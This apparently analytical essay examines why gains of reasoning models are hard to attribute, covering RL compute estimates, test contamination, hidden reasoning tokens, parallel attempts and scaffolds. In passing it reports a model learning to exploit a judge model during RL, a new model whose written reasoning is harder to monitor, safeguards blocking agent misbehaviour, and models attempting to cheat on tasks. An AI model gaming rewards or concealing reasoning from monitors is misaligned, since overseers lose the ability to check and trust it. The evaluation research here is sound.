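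OpenAI described the step in words when it released o3 in April 2025. The launch post by OpenAI (2025) reports "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Two possible causes of the gain, c and n, therefore rose by the same factor at the same time. A simple model shows why that is a problem. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds p points to a score and each tenfold increase in reasoning length adds q points:

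gain = p × log₁₀(c₁ / c₀) + q × log₁₀(n₁ / n₀)

Both ratios are 10, so both logarithms are 1 and the gain is p + q. A gain of 30 points fits p = 25 and q = 5 as well as p = 5 and q = 25. Results on more benchmarks don't help, because each benchmark has its own p and q. A later step with ten times the RL compute and the same reasoning length would give p, provided that p and everything else had stayed the same.

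The two tenfold increases may also overlap. RL compute includes the compute used to generate attempts, so if o3's attempts during training were ten times as long as o1's, RL compute would have risen about tenfold with the same number of attempts.

OpenAI offered some evidence that longer reasoning does not fully explain o3's gains over o1. According to the launch post, o3 outperforms o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and waiting time, and scores higher on AIME 2025 at the same cost. But several other explanations remain, partly because OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, which changed both the training tasks and the tools.

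### Estimating RL compute from tokens and hardware

Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for RL, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The token method multiplies the number of tokens in all the model's attempts at the training tasks by the number of parameters and by the operations needed per parameter for each token. That last number is usually about 6, with 2 operations for running the network forwards and 4 for adjusting it.

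Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, is a simple case. Its RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI took 10,000 tokens as the length of an average attempt, which it read off a graph. That gives

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

and, at 6 operations for each of 14 billion parameters, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of that speed they actually achieve. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours on H100s for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the result is 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10²³.

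| Model | Method | Estimated RL compute (FLOP) | Share of the base model's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Hardware | 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Tokens | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

The R1 figure comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and covers the run that produced R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly on the V3 base. The estimate takes about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from graphs in DeepSeek's first paper on R1. That paper did not give the number of attempts per step, so the essay uses figures from an earlier DeepSeek project, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each. It calls these figures its biggest source of uncertainty. Together, the numbers imply about 2 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters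 for each token, and the essay counts 8 operations per parameter instead of 6 because V3's design requires unusually large amounts of compute to process long texts. This gives a total of about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

DeepSeek later published the actual running time. The supplement to *Nature*'s version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips:

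| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP is almost certainly too high. To do that much arithmetic in 101,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to average 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is more than the H800's peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision, as given in Epoch AI's essay. Even with the 2 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI gives for the H100, the chips would have had to run at more than 80% of their peak, whereas Epoch AI calculates in the essay that DeepSeek reached only 23% when pretraining V3. At 23% of the H800's peak, the R1-Zero run would have used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4% of V3's pretraining compute instead of 20%.

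The true figure could be much lower still. For a smaller 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way, the supplement gives 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per step. That is 128 times fewer than the essay assumed for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero had the same settings, its RL compute was only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and its chips ran at just under 1% of their peak. Low utilisation is normal in RL, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in pretraining and may wait for the longest attempts to finish, but how low is guesswork. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% for RL in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. So even though R1-Zero's training hours are known, the number of operations is uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

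An apparent rise in RL compute from one model to another may also come from estimating the two in different ways. In the first table, R1 appears to have had six times as much RL compute as Llama-Nemotron Ultra. But Llama-Nemotron Ultra used more chip-hours, at 140,000 compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The 21-day extension that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000. These chip-hour counts don't allow for differences between chips.

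An estimate of R1's RL compute is also a weak guide to o1's, although the two models had similar benchmark scores. o1 cost much more to run, so Epoch AI suspected that it was the larger model, and a larger model needs more operations for each token. Benchmark scores don't indicate RL compute either. Llama-Nemotron Ultra matched R1 and o1 on benchmarks, and Phi-4-reasoning also scored impressively with a tiny RL stage.

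### What to count

Phi-4-reasoning needed so little RL partly because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which had already been through a lot of RL. Nvidia likewise fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning from R1. In both cases, the new model learned by imitation what another developer's model had learned through RL, and the new model's RL compute doesn't include that earlier training.

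Training a model to imitate examples takes little compute. The R1 supplement lists about 805,000 fine-tuning examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, which took 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining compute. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning samples, most of them correct solutions that an earlier RL checkpoint had produced. Epoch AI concluded that a limited amount of such fine-tuning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and saw this as a reason for OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning secret.

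DeepSeek's V4 learned to match the outputs of more than ten RL-trained specialist models, which makes its RL compute harder to define. The reported figure could be very low if it counts only RL on the final model's own weights, or much higher if it includes RL on the specialists. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question about synthetic data, asking whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training text.

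Experiments and failed runs also use compute. DeepSeek's total of 147,000 hours leaves out preparatory work with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. For whole companies, Denain and Wu compared the cost of released models' final training runs with all spending on compute for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). These figures include pretraining, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. They also measure spending rather than operations, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

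For attribution, it makes sense to count the operations that changed the released weights or produced training data for them, and to leave out experiments. The aim is to estimate what score the model would have reached with less RL, and an abandoned experiment did not train the model. But experiments help developers find better tasks and settings, and that benefit appears in the formula under d or in the training method. A developer could double its spending on RL research, leave c unchanged, and still release a much better model.

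The total size of a training run doesn't show how much RL it included. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer reasoning training. Total spending falls by about nine-tenths, while post-training's share of it rises from 1% to 9%. The same caution applies in 2026. OpenAI described the run behind GPT-6 Astra as its largest, but RL could have been a large or a small share of it.

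Some evidence suggests that RL's share of training compute has grown. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all developers were still spending little on RL, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* also describes RL budgets as generally small compared with those for pretraining. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute grew tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. The forecast used R1 as a rough starting point, but if the R1 estimate was five times too high, that date would come only two to four months later. On this reasoning, a developer in 2026 could hardly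 repeat the jump in RL compute between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, so a large gain in a recent generation is less likely to come from a tenfold increase in RL compute alone.

### Practising for the test

The R1 supplement also describes the training tasks in unusual detail. DeepSeek's RL data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs in real software, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek used another 66,000 general questions to train R1 to be helpful and harmless. The maths questions ranged from school exams to Olympiad problems, and a program could check the model's answers against a reference. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

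Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour problems whose answers are easy to check automatically. Every AIME answer is a whole number, and GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions. Developers therefore tend to train on tasks that resemble the tests, even when they aren't trying to inflate their scores. A higher AIME score could mean that a model has become generally better at mathematics, that it has had more practice at short-answer contest problems, or that it saw the questions during training. A user who wants help with a proof benefits mainly from general improvement.

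Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, investigated a case in which the test questions had leaked. In earlier experiments, RL had raised the maths scores of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Meta's Llama. Either Qwen2.5 had memorised the test problems, or it was so good at maths that almost any further training helped.

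The team tested for memorised problems by showing each model the first 60% of a problem's text and asking it to continue. The table gives the share of problems for which the model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

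Being good at maths doesn't enable anyone to deduce the missing words of a maths problem. The two AIME rows are the most informative because they come from the same competition in successive years, one before and one after the release of Qwen2.5. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 20% is six problems, but the MATH-500 result is based on 500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

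Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, so that no model could have seen them. Each is a random expression of 1 to 20 steps built from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed its best result from 16 tries before training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. If the model's mathematical ability had explained the earlier result, random rewards should have helped here too.

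Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the effect of random rewards. The RL method limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, in their example to 1.2 times its old value. If the old probability is 0.5, the limit is 0.6 and often applies. If the old probability is 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of likely tokens more than they lower it. Most tokens in a memorised solution are already likely, so even random rewards make the model recite it more reliably.

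Part of the apparent gain from RL came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5's base models score much worse on MATH-500 when questions are in the standard chat format, which they had not seen in pretraining. RL trained the model to handle that format, and much of the improvement only restored the score the base model could already reach without it. Anyone who compared the RL model with the base model's chat-format score would credit RL with reasoning ability the base model already had.

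The new problems test arithmetic, a narrower skill than contest mathematics, and the team had to use a different reward for them because the model rarely got the exact decimal answer. The random-reward result therefore can't show how much of an ordinary RL gain on MATH-500 comes from memory. But the completion test is strong evidence of leaked questions, and Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 models. Leaked questions create an interaction between the base model and RL, as in world C, because some of the points need both pretraining to store the answers and RL to make the model produce them.

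Newer models usually have newer training data, which complicates comparisons between generations. For example, the 2025 AIME took place in February 2025, between the stated knowledge cut-offs of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Going by those dates, only GPT-5.2 could have seen the problems and published solutions in training. A higher score for GPT-5.2 on that test would therefore be hard to interpret, regardless of how its RL had changed.

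Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. It checked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. Such a search can find copied or paraphrased questions, but it does not remove the advantage a model has on a command-line test after practising hundreds of other command-line tasks.

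### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this advantage "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it. To correct for it, they give every model the same task-relevant training before comparing scores.

They applied it to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To compare old and new models at equal pretraining compute, they fitted the formula

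accuracy = a × max(0, log C − k) + θ × new + r

Here C is pretraining compute, k is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. The variable "new" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and fitted the formula again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K.

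| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With equal practice, the newer models' lead almost disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. The lower half of the table shows a check on this method, in which the team gave some older models extra practice. This produced a lead about as large as that of the newer models, and equal practice then removed it.

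Another of their experiments separates the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. Researchers usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the team listed the same answers as options A to D, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions.

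The experiment shows that the newer models' lead came largely from task-related training, but this doesn't mean the newer models were no better. Equal practice compares what models can do after preparation. If a newer model already has a useful skill when released and an older one needs 600,000 examples to acquire it, the newer one is better for anyone who uses it as released.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and the most difficult problems in MATH, and with 36 instruction-tuned or chat-tuned models. All the models tested are older than today's reasoning models, so the size of the effect may differ now. The method is still feasible for reasoning models with public weights on short-answer tests. It is hard to apply to closed models, because the tester has to be able to train them. It is also hard to apply to tests in which a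 model works for hours with tools, because equal practice would require many long training attempts for every model compared.

### Why more RL and better tasks look the same from outside

Suppose a new generation scores 10 points higher on a software benchmark, and only its RL has changed, while its base model, reasoning length, tools and scaffold have stayed the same. The score could have risen because the developer ran more RL or chose better tasks. Shen and colleagues fitted a law to their chess models in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed number of points. If that number is allowed to depend on the tasks, the law can illustrate both explanations.

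Suppose the old model was trained with 100 times a reference amount of RL compute, on tasks that add 5 points per tenfold increase. It then scores 5 × 2 = 10 points above the reference score. If the developer keeps the tasks and uses 100 times as much compute as before, the new model scores 5 × 4 = 20 points above the reference. If the developer instead keeps the compute the same and trains on tasks that add 10 points per tenfold increase, the new model scores 10 × 2 = 20 points above it. The published scores are identical, although the first route uses 100 times as much compute and the second depends on finding or writing better tasks.

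In practice a developer will usually increase RL compute and change the tasks at the same time. Epoch AI pointed out that suitable problems are limited and that it may be hard to find, write or generate enough varied ones to keep scaling. A tenfold larger run therefore needs new tasks, unless the model repeats the old ones many times. Changing the tasks also changes the compute. If a developer replaces maths problems that take 10,000 tokens with the same number of attempts at software tasks that take 100,000, RL compute rises about tenfold. Even a published figure for RL compute would then partly reflect the choice of tasks.

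The effect of RL also depends on how answers are rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes one DeepSeek run in which a second model judged how helpful the answers were. With more RL, the judge's ratings rose but performance on programming-contest problems fell, because the model in training was learning to exploit flaws in the judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) add in their survey of reward methods, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that the RL algorithm, data selection and answer sampling all interact with the reward, so a benchmark gain may come from a peculiarity of the training process rather than from better reasoning.

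Comparing scores on very different tests offers some evidence of what caused a gain. GPT-6 Astra improved far more on Terminal-Bench Science than on DeepSWE, which could be due to targeted practice on scientific computing, or to a general improvement if the remaining DeepSWE problems are unusually hard. Gains on tasks that a developer never trained for would be better evidence of broad learning. SemiAnalysis gives the example of working out where a photograph was taken, which it says models learned to do well without explicit training. Outsiders usually can't confirm such claims because they don't have the list of training tasks. Even a confirmed case wouldn't show whether the gain came from more compute or from the choice of tasks, since a model could acquire a broad skill through a longer RL run or a more varied set of problems.

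## Hidden reasoning tokens and parallel attempts

Outsiders know more about the length of a model's reasoning (n in the score formula) than about its base model or RL. Developers charge by the token, so they have to report how many tokens a model produced. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide the reasoning itself, and a token count is only loosely related to inference compute, the number of arithmetic operations a model uses to answer.

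### What developers show

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens but hides their text, though programmers can request a summary. On the newest Claude models, the reasoning field is empty unless the programmer requests a summary, which a different model writes, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*. Google also provides summaries on request and reports the number of what it calls thinking tokens.

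| | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Never | Never | Never |
| Summary | On request | On request | On request |
| Token count | Separate count for reasoning | Part of the total output count | Separate count for reasoning |
| Charge | All reasoning tokens | All reasoning tokens | All reasoning tokens |

The last column applies to Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, and Gemini 4 may differ.

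Sometimes even the count of reasoning tokens is missing. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, shows a usage report with 15 prompt tokens, 18 answer tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning tokens.

Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning by default than it used to. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of their reasoning, with more detail in the first few lines, unless the programmer turns the summary off. Differences between the visible reasoning of an older and a newer Claude model would therefore mostly reflect display settings.

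The developers say little about why they hide the text, and Google's guide gives no reason. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse". Several Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI cites distillation as the reason for a related restriction, which deletes saved reasoning when a programmer moves a conversation to another model family or a less capable model. Concern about distillation would also explain hiding the text, as Epoch AI suggested.

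### Checking the count

Because the reasoning text is hidden, users can't check the token count on their bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it "token inflation" when a provider adds hidden tokens that raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could, for example, pad the reasoning with irrelevant text. Publishing the reasoning wouldn't prevent this, because the model would have actually generated the padding. The paper treats inflation as a potential risk and proposes that auditors check whether the reported count is plausible for the question and answer.

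*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) follows this approach by estimating how long the hidden reasoning should have been. The method would be hard to apply across generations. If an auditor's estimates came from models that reason at length, an accurate count for a new model that reasons briefly would look suspicious, and a provider that inflated the count to the old level would pass the audit.

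*CoIn* (2025) instead has a trusted third party check both the number of hidden tokens and whether they contain genuine reasoning about the question. In experiments, it detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. A provider would probably have to cooperate with the auditor, since users can't access the hidden tokens.

Even a perfect audit would confirm only how many tokens the model wrote and whether they were relevant, not how much computation each token took.

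### From tokens to compute

At about 2 operations per parameter for each token, the compute for one answer is roughly

operations = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens

This leaves out the compute used for attention to earlier text, which grows with the length of the reasoning. In the following invented example, the new model generates half as many tokens as the old one but uses 50% more compute per question.

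| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Reasoning tokens per question | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per question | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

A launch announcement could truthfully call a new, larger model twice as token-efficient. Outsiders couldn't correct for the difference in size, because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts.

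Differences between tokenizers add another error. Suppose the old model used 20,000 tokens and the new model uses 10,000, but the new tokenizer fits 25% more text into each token. The new model's 10,000 tokens then hold as much text as 12,500 of the old model's, so its reasoning is 37.5% shorter, although the token count fell by 50%.

Prices give a rough idea of how far tokens and cost can diverge. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Token use fell almost ninefold but cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra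 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's output is cheaper only on tasks where it writes less than 60% as many tokens as Sol. Prices also include a profit margin and depend on how efficiently the developer runs its chips, so they don't convert directly into operations.

Effort labels don't solve the problem, because both the amount of reasoning behind a label and the default level can change between generations. The default is "high" for Gemini 3 Flash but "medium" for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The change is larger between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. If an API request doesn't include a thinking setting, Opus 4.8 answers without thinking, while Opus 5 thinks first. Part of any gain in a test run this way would come from switching reasoning on.

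Setting a token budget doesn't fix the length either. Google warns that Gemini models may go over or under theirs. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" and recommends a maximum number of output tokens for anyone who needs a strict limit. But a strict limit stops the model even if it is still reasoning. According to OpenAI, a response can reach its limit before the model has written any visible answer. A tester would normally mark that response wrong, even though the model might have answered correctly with a few thousand more tokens.

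Published average token counts can mislead, because a new model can use fewer tokens on average while using more on the problems where it improved. Suppose an old model uses 5,000 tokens on each of 90 easy problems and 155,000 on each of 10 hard ones, for an average of 20,000. The new model uses 2,000 on each easy problem and 170,000 on each hard one, for an average of 18,800. If both models solve all the easy problems and the new one solves more of the hard ones, its whole gain came on problems where it reasoned for longer, even though its average fell.

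### Several attempts at once

A product can also run several chains of reasoning on the same question and combine the results, for instance by taking the most common answer. If each chain answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the chains are independent, the majority of five chains is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 about 85%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that a single chain usually gets wrong. If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

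The benefit is larger when a program can recognise a correct answer, such as code that passes its tests, because only one chain has to succeed. If each chain has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

In each case the weights are the same and the chains are no longer than before. Waiting time is a poor guide to compute. Five chains use about five times as many tokens as one, but they can run at the same time on different chips, so the user may wait hardly any longer.

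With parallel attempts, n also has to be given as two numbers, the number of chains and the length of each. Six chains of 10,000 tokens and one chain of 60,000 have the same total but may score differently. In a long chain, the model can build on and correct its earlier steps, while separate chains can't use one another's work until the product merges them.

Users can't always tell whether they are paying for a longer chain of reasoning or for parallel chains. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, which users can set separately from the effort level. OpenAI describes pro mode only as performing more "model work", all of which it charges for. That work could be a longer chain, parallel chains or a mixture. *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, a newsletter article, similarly describes the earlier o3-pro as a version of o3 that uses more tokens and responds much more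 slowly. A comparison between generations has to match the mode as well as the effort level.

### Two models called o3

The best-known case of parallel attempts is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI invited ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that owns the benchmark, to test a preview of o3 in December 2024, four months before the public release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The table shows the results for 100 puzzles that are not public.

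| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle at $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |

Dividing the total tokens by the number of puzzles and samples gives the same tokens per sample in both columns, so the model didn't reason for longer per attempt in the high-compute test. It made about 170 times as many attempts and gained 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The attempts must have run largely in parallel, since 57 million tokens per puzzle in 13.8 minutes is almost 69,000 tokens a second. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked internally, including whether a second model evaluated its chains of thought.

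The figures for 400 public puzzles are less consistent, implying about 46,000 tokens per sample at low compute but only 23,000 at high compute. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference.

ARC Prize changed its cost estimates for o3 repeatedly after the test was over. o3 had no official price at first. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reports that the estimate for the high-compute test rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle when the foundation adopted the prices of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price, which gives the $4,560 in the table. It seems not to have updated one row of its own table. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for the low-compute test on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for that test, but at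 $80 per million tokens its 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. The compute was the same throughout, so using cost to measure it would have given answers that differed by a factor of ten.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the name o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the same 100 puzzles. At medium effort, the model returned answers to only 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort it returned answers to only 37, of which 82% were correct. If ARC Prize had counted the missing 63 as wrong, the high-effort score would have been about 30%, lower than the score at low effort. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing puzzles tended to be harder.

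OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models differed in several ways:

- The released o3 could process images, while the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products.
- The preview's training had included 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. OpenAI didn't train the released model on them directly, though it may have seen some of them online.
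- The amount of compute that the preview used per puzzle wasn't available for the released model.

Any of these could explain much of the fall from 75.7% or 87.5% to 53%. ARC Prize never tested a preview without the puzzle training, so the effect of that training is unknown. Scores for "o3" range from 41% to 87.5%, so the measured gain from o1 to o3, or from o3 to a later model, depends on which score an analyst picks.

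The foundation couldn't tell whether the released o3 also used parallel attempts. It noted that systems with a single chain of reasoning typically reached about 30% on the benchmark. It suggested that "advanced sampling" might explain why o3 did so much better, but called this speculative. Averages in its token data are misleading because wrong answers tended to use more tokens than correct ones, and because on puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

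### Fewer written steps

A token count also misses any work the model does without writing it down. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributed this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, and partly to its "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps".

The model in the first section wrote out two smaller products before answering that 17 × 24 is 408. Another model might write only 408, giving it a reasoning token count of zero. It has still done the multiplication, but inside the network, during the forward passes (single runs through all the layers) that produce the answer.

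If Astra does more of its work this way than Sol did, comparing their token counts understates how much work Astra does. The error is probably smaller on hard problems, because OpenAI also found that Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out also makes it harder to tell which change produced a gain. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that models' ability to reason within a single forward pass appears to be growing exponentially, and that RL doesn't seem to be driving this trend, which may require larger models. Shorter written reasoning could therefore come partly from a better base model. Suppose an old model scores 60 with 10,000 tokens per problem and a new one scores 60 with 4,000. If the new model uses 2.5 times as many parameters per token, both need the same compute to reach 60, and the larger network, rather than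 better RL, could account for the whole saving in tokens.

A model may also write less because its developer trained it to be concise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The lower token count reflects a saving in compute if the missing text was only repetition. The saving may be smaller if the model now does the same steps internally, and there may be none if the network is also larger.

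Testing both generations with reasoning switched off would help separate these explanations. If the new model did much better, it would be doing more work inside each forward pass, whereas a model that had only become more concise would score about the same. Outsiders can't run this test on the newest models because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let users turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5.

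## Tools, scaffolds and test settings

A tester can affect a reasoning model's score without changing its weights. The tester chooses the tools (u) and the scaffold (h) in the score formula, how many turns or hours the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and what counts as a success. If any of these conditions change between two generations, the published gain includes the effect of that change.

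### Retries, safeguards, tools and grading

Retries distort a comparison between generations little if both get the same number of attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. The gain is 32.1 points with one attempt and 30.5 with four. Comparing Astra's four attempts with Sol's one would inflate the apparent gain to 43.3 points.

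Retries also helped Sol less than a simple calculation suggests. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so it kept failing on many of the same tasks.

The scaffold can also include safeguards. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review that can block a model's actions. OpenAI tested both generations on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review. The table gives the failure rates.

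| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

In this rare case, the developer published results for both the old and new models, each with and without Auto-review. The new model alone cuts failures by 19.6 points, and Auto-review alone cuts them by 17.7. Together they cut failures by only 20.2 points, because they mostly prevent the same ones. Someone who already used Auto-review therefore gained only 2.5 points from the new model.

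When a scaffold lets a model run code, the model can build its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing puzzle games in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people it tested on the same games had no code interpreter.

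OpenAI's launch table doesn't show how much tools add to scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it lists only results with tools, and none for Sol. On the computer-use test ScreenSpot-Pro, Sol scored 76.9% and Astra 92.7%, both without tools, and the table has no results with tools.

The rule for grading can matter more than any of these conditions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat:

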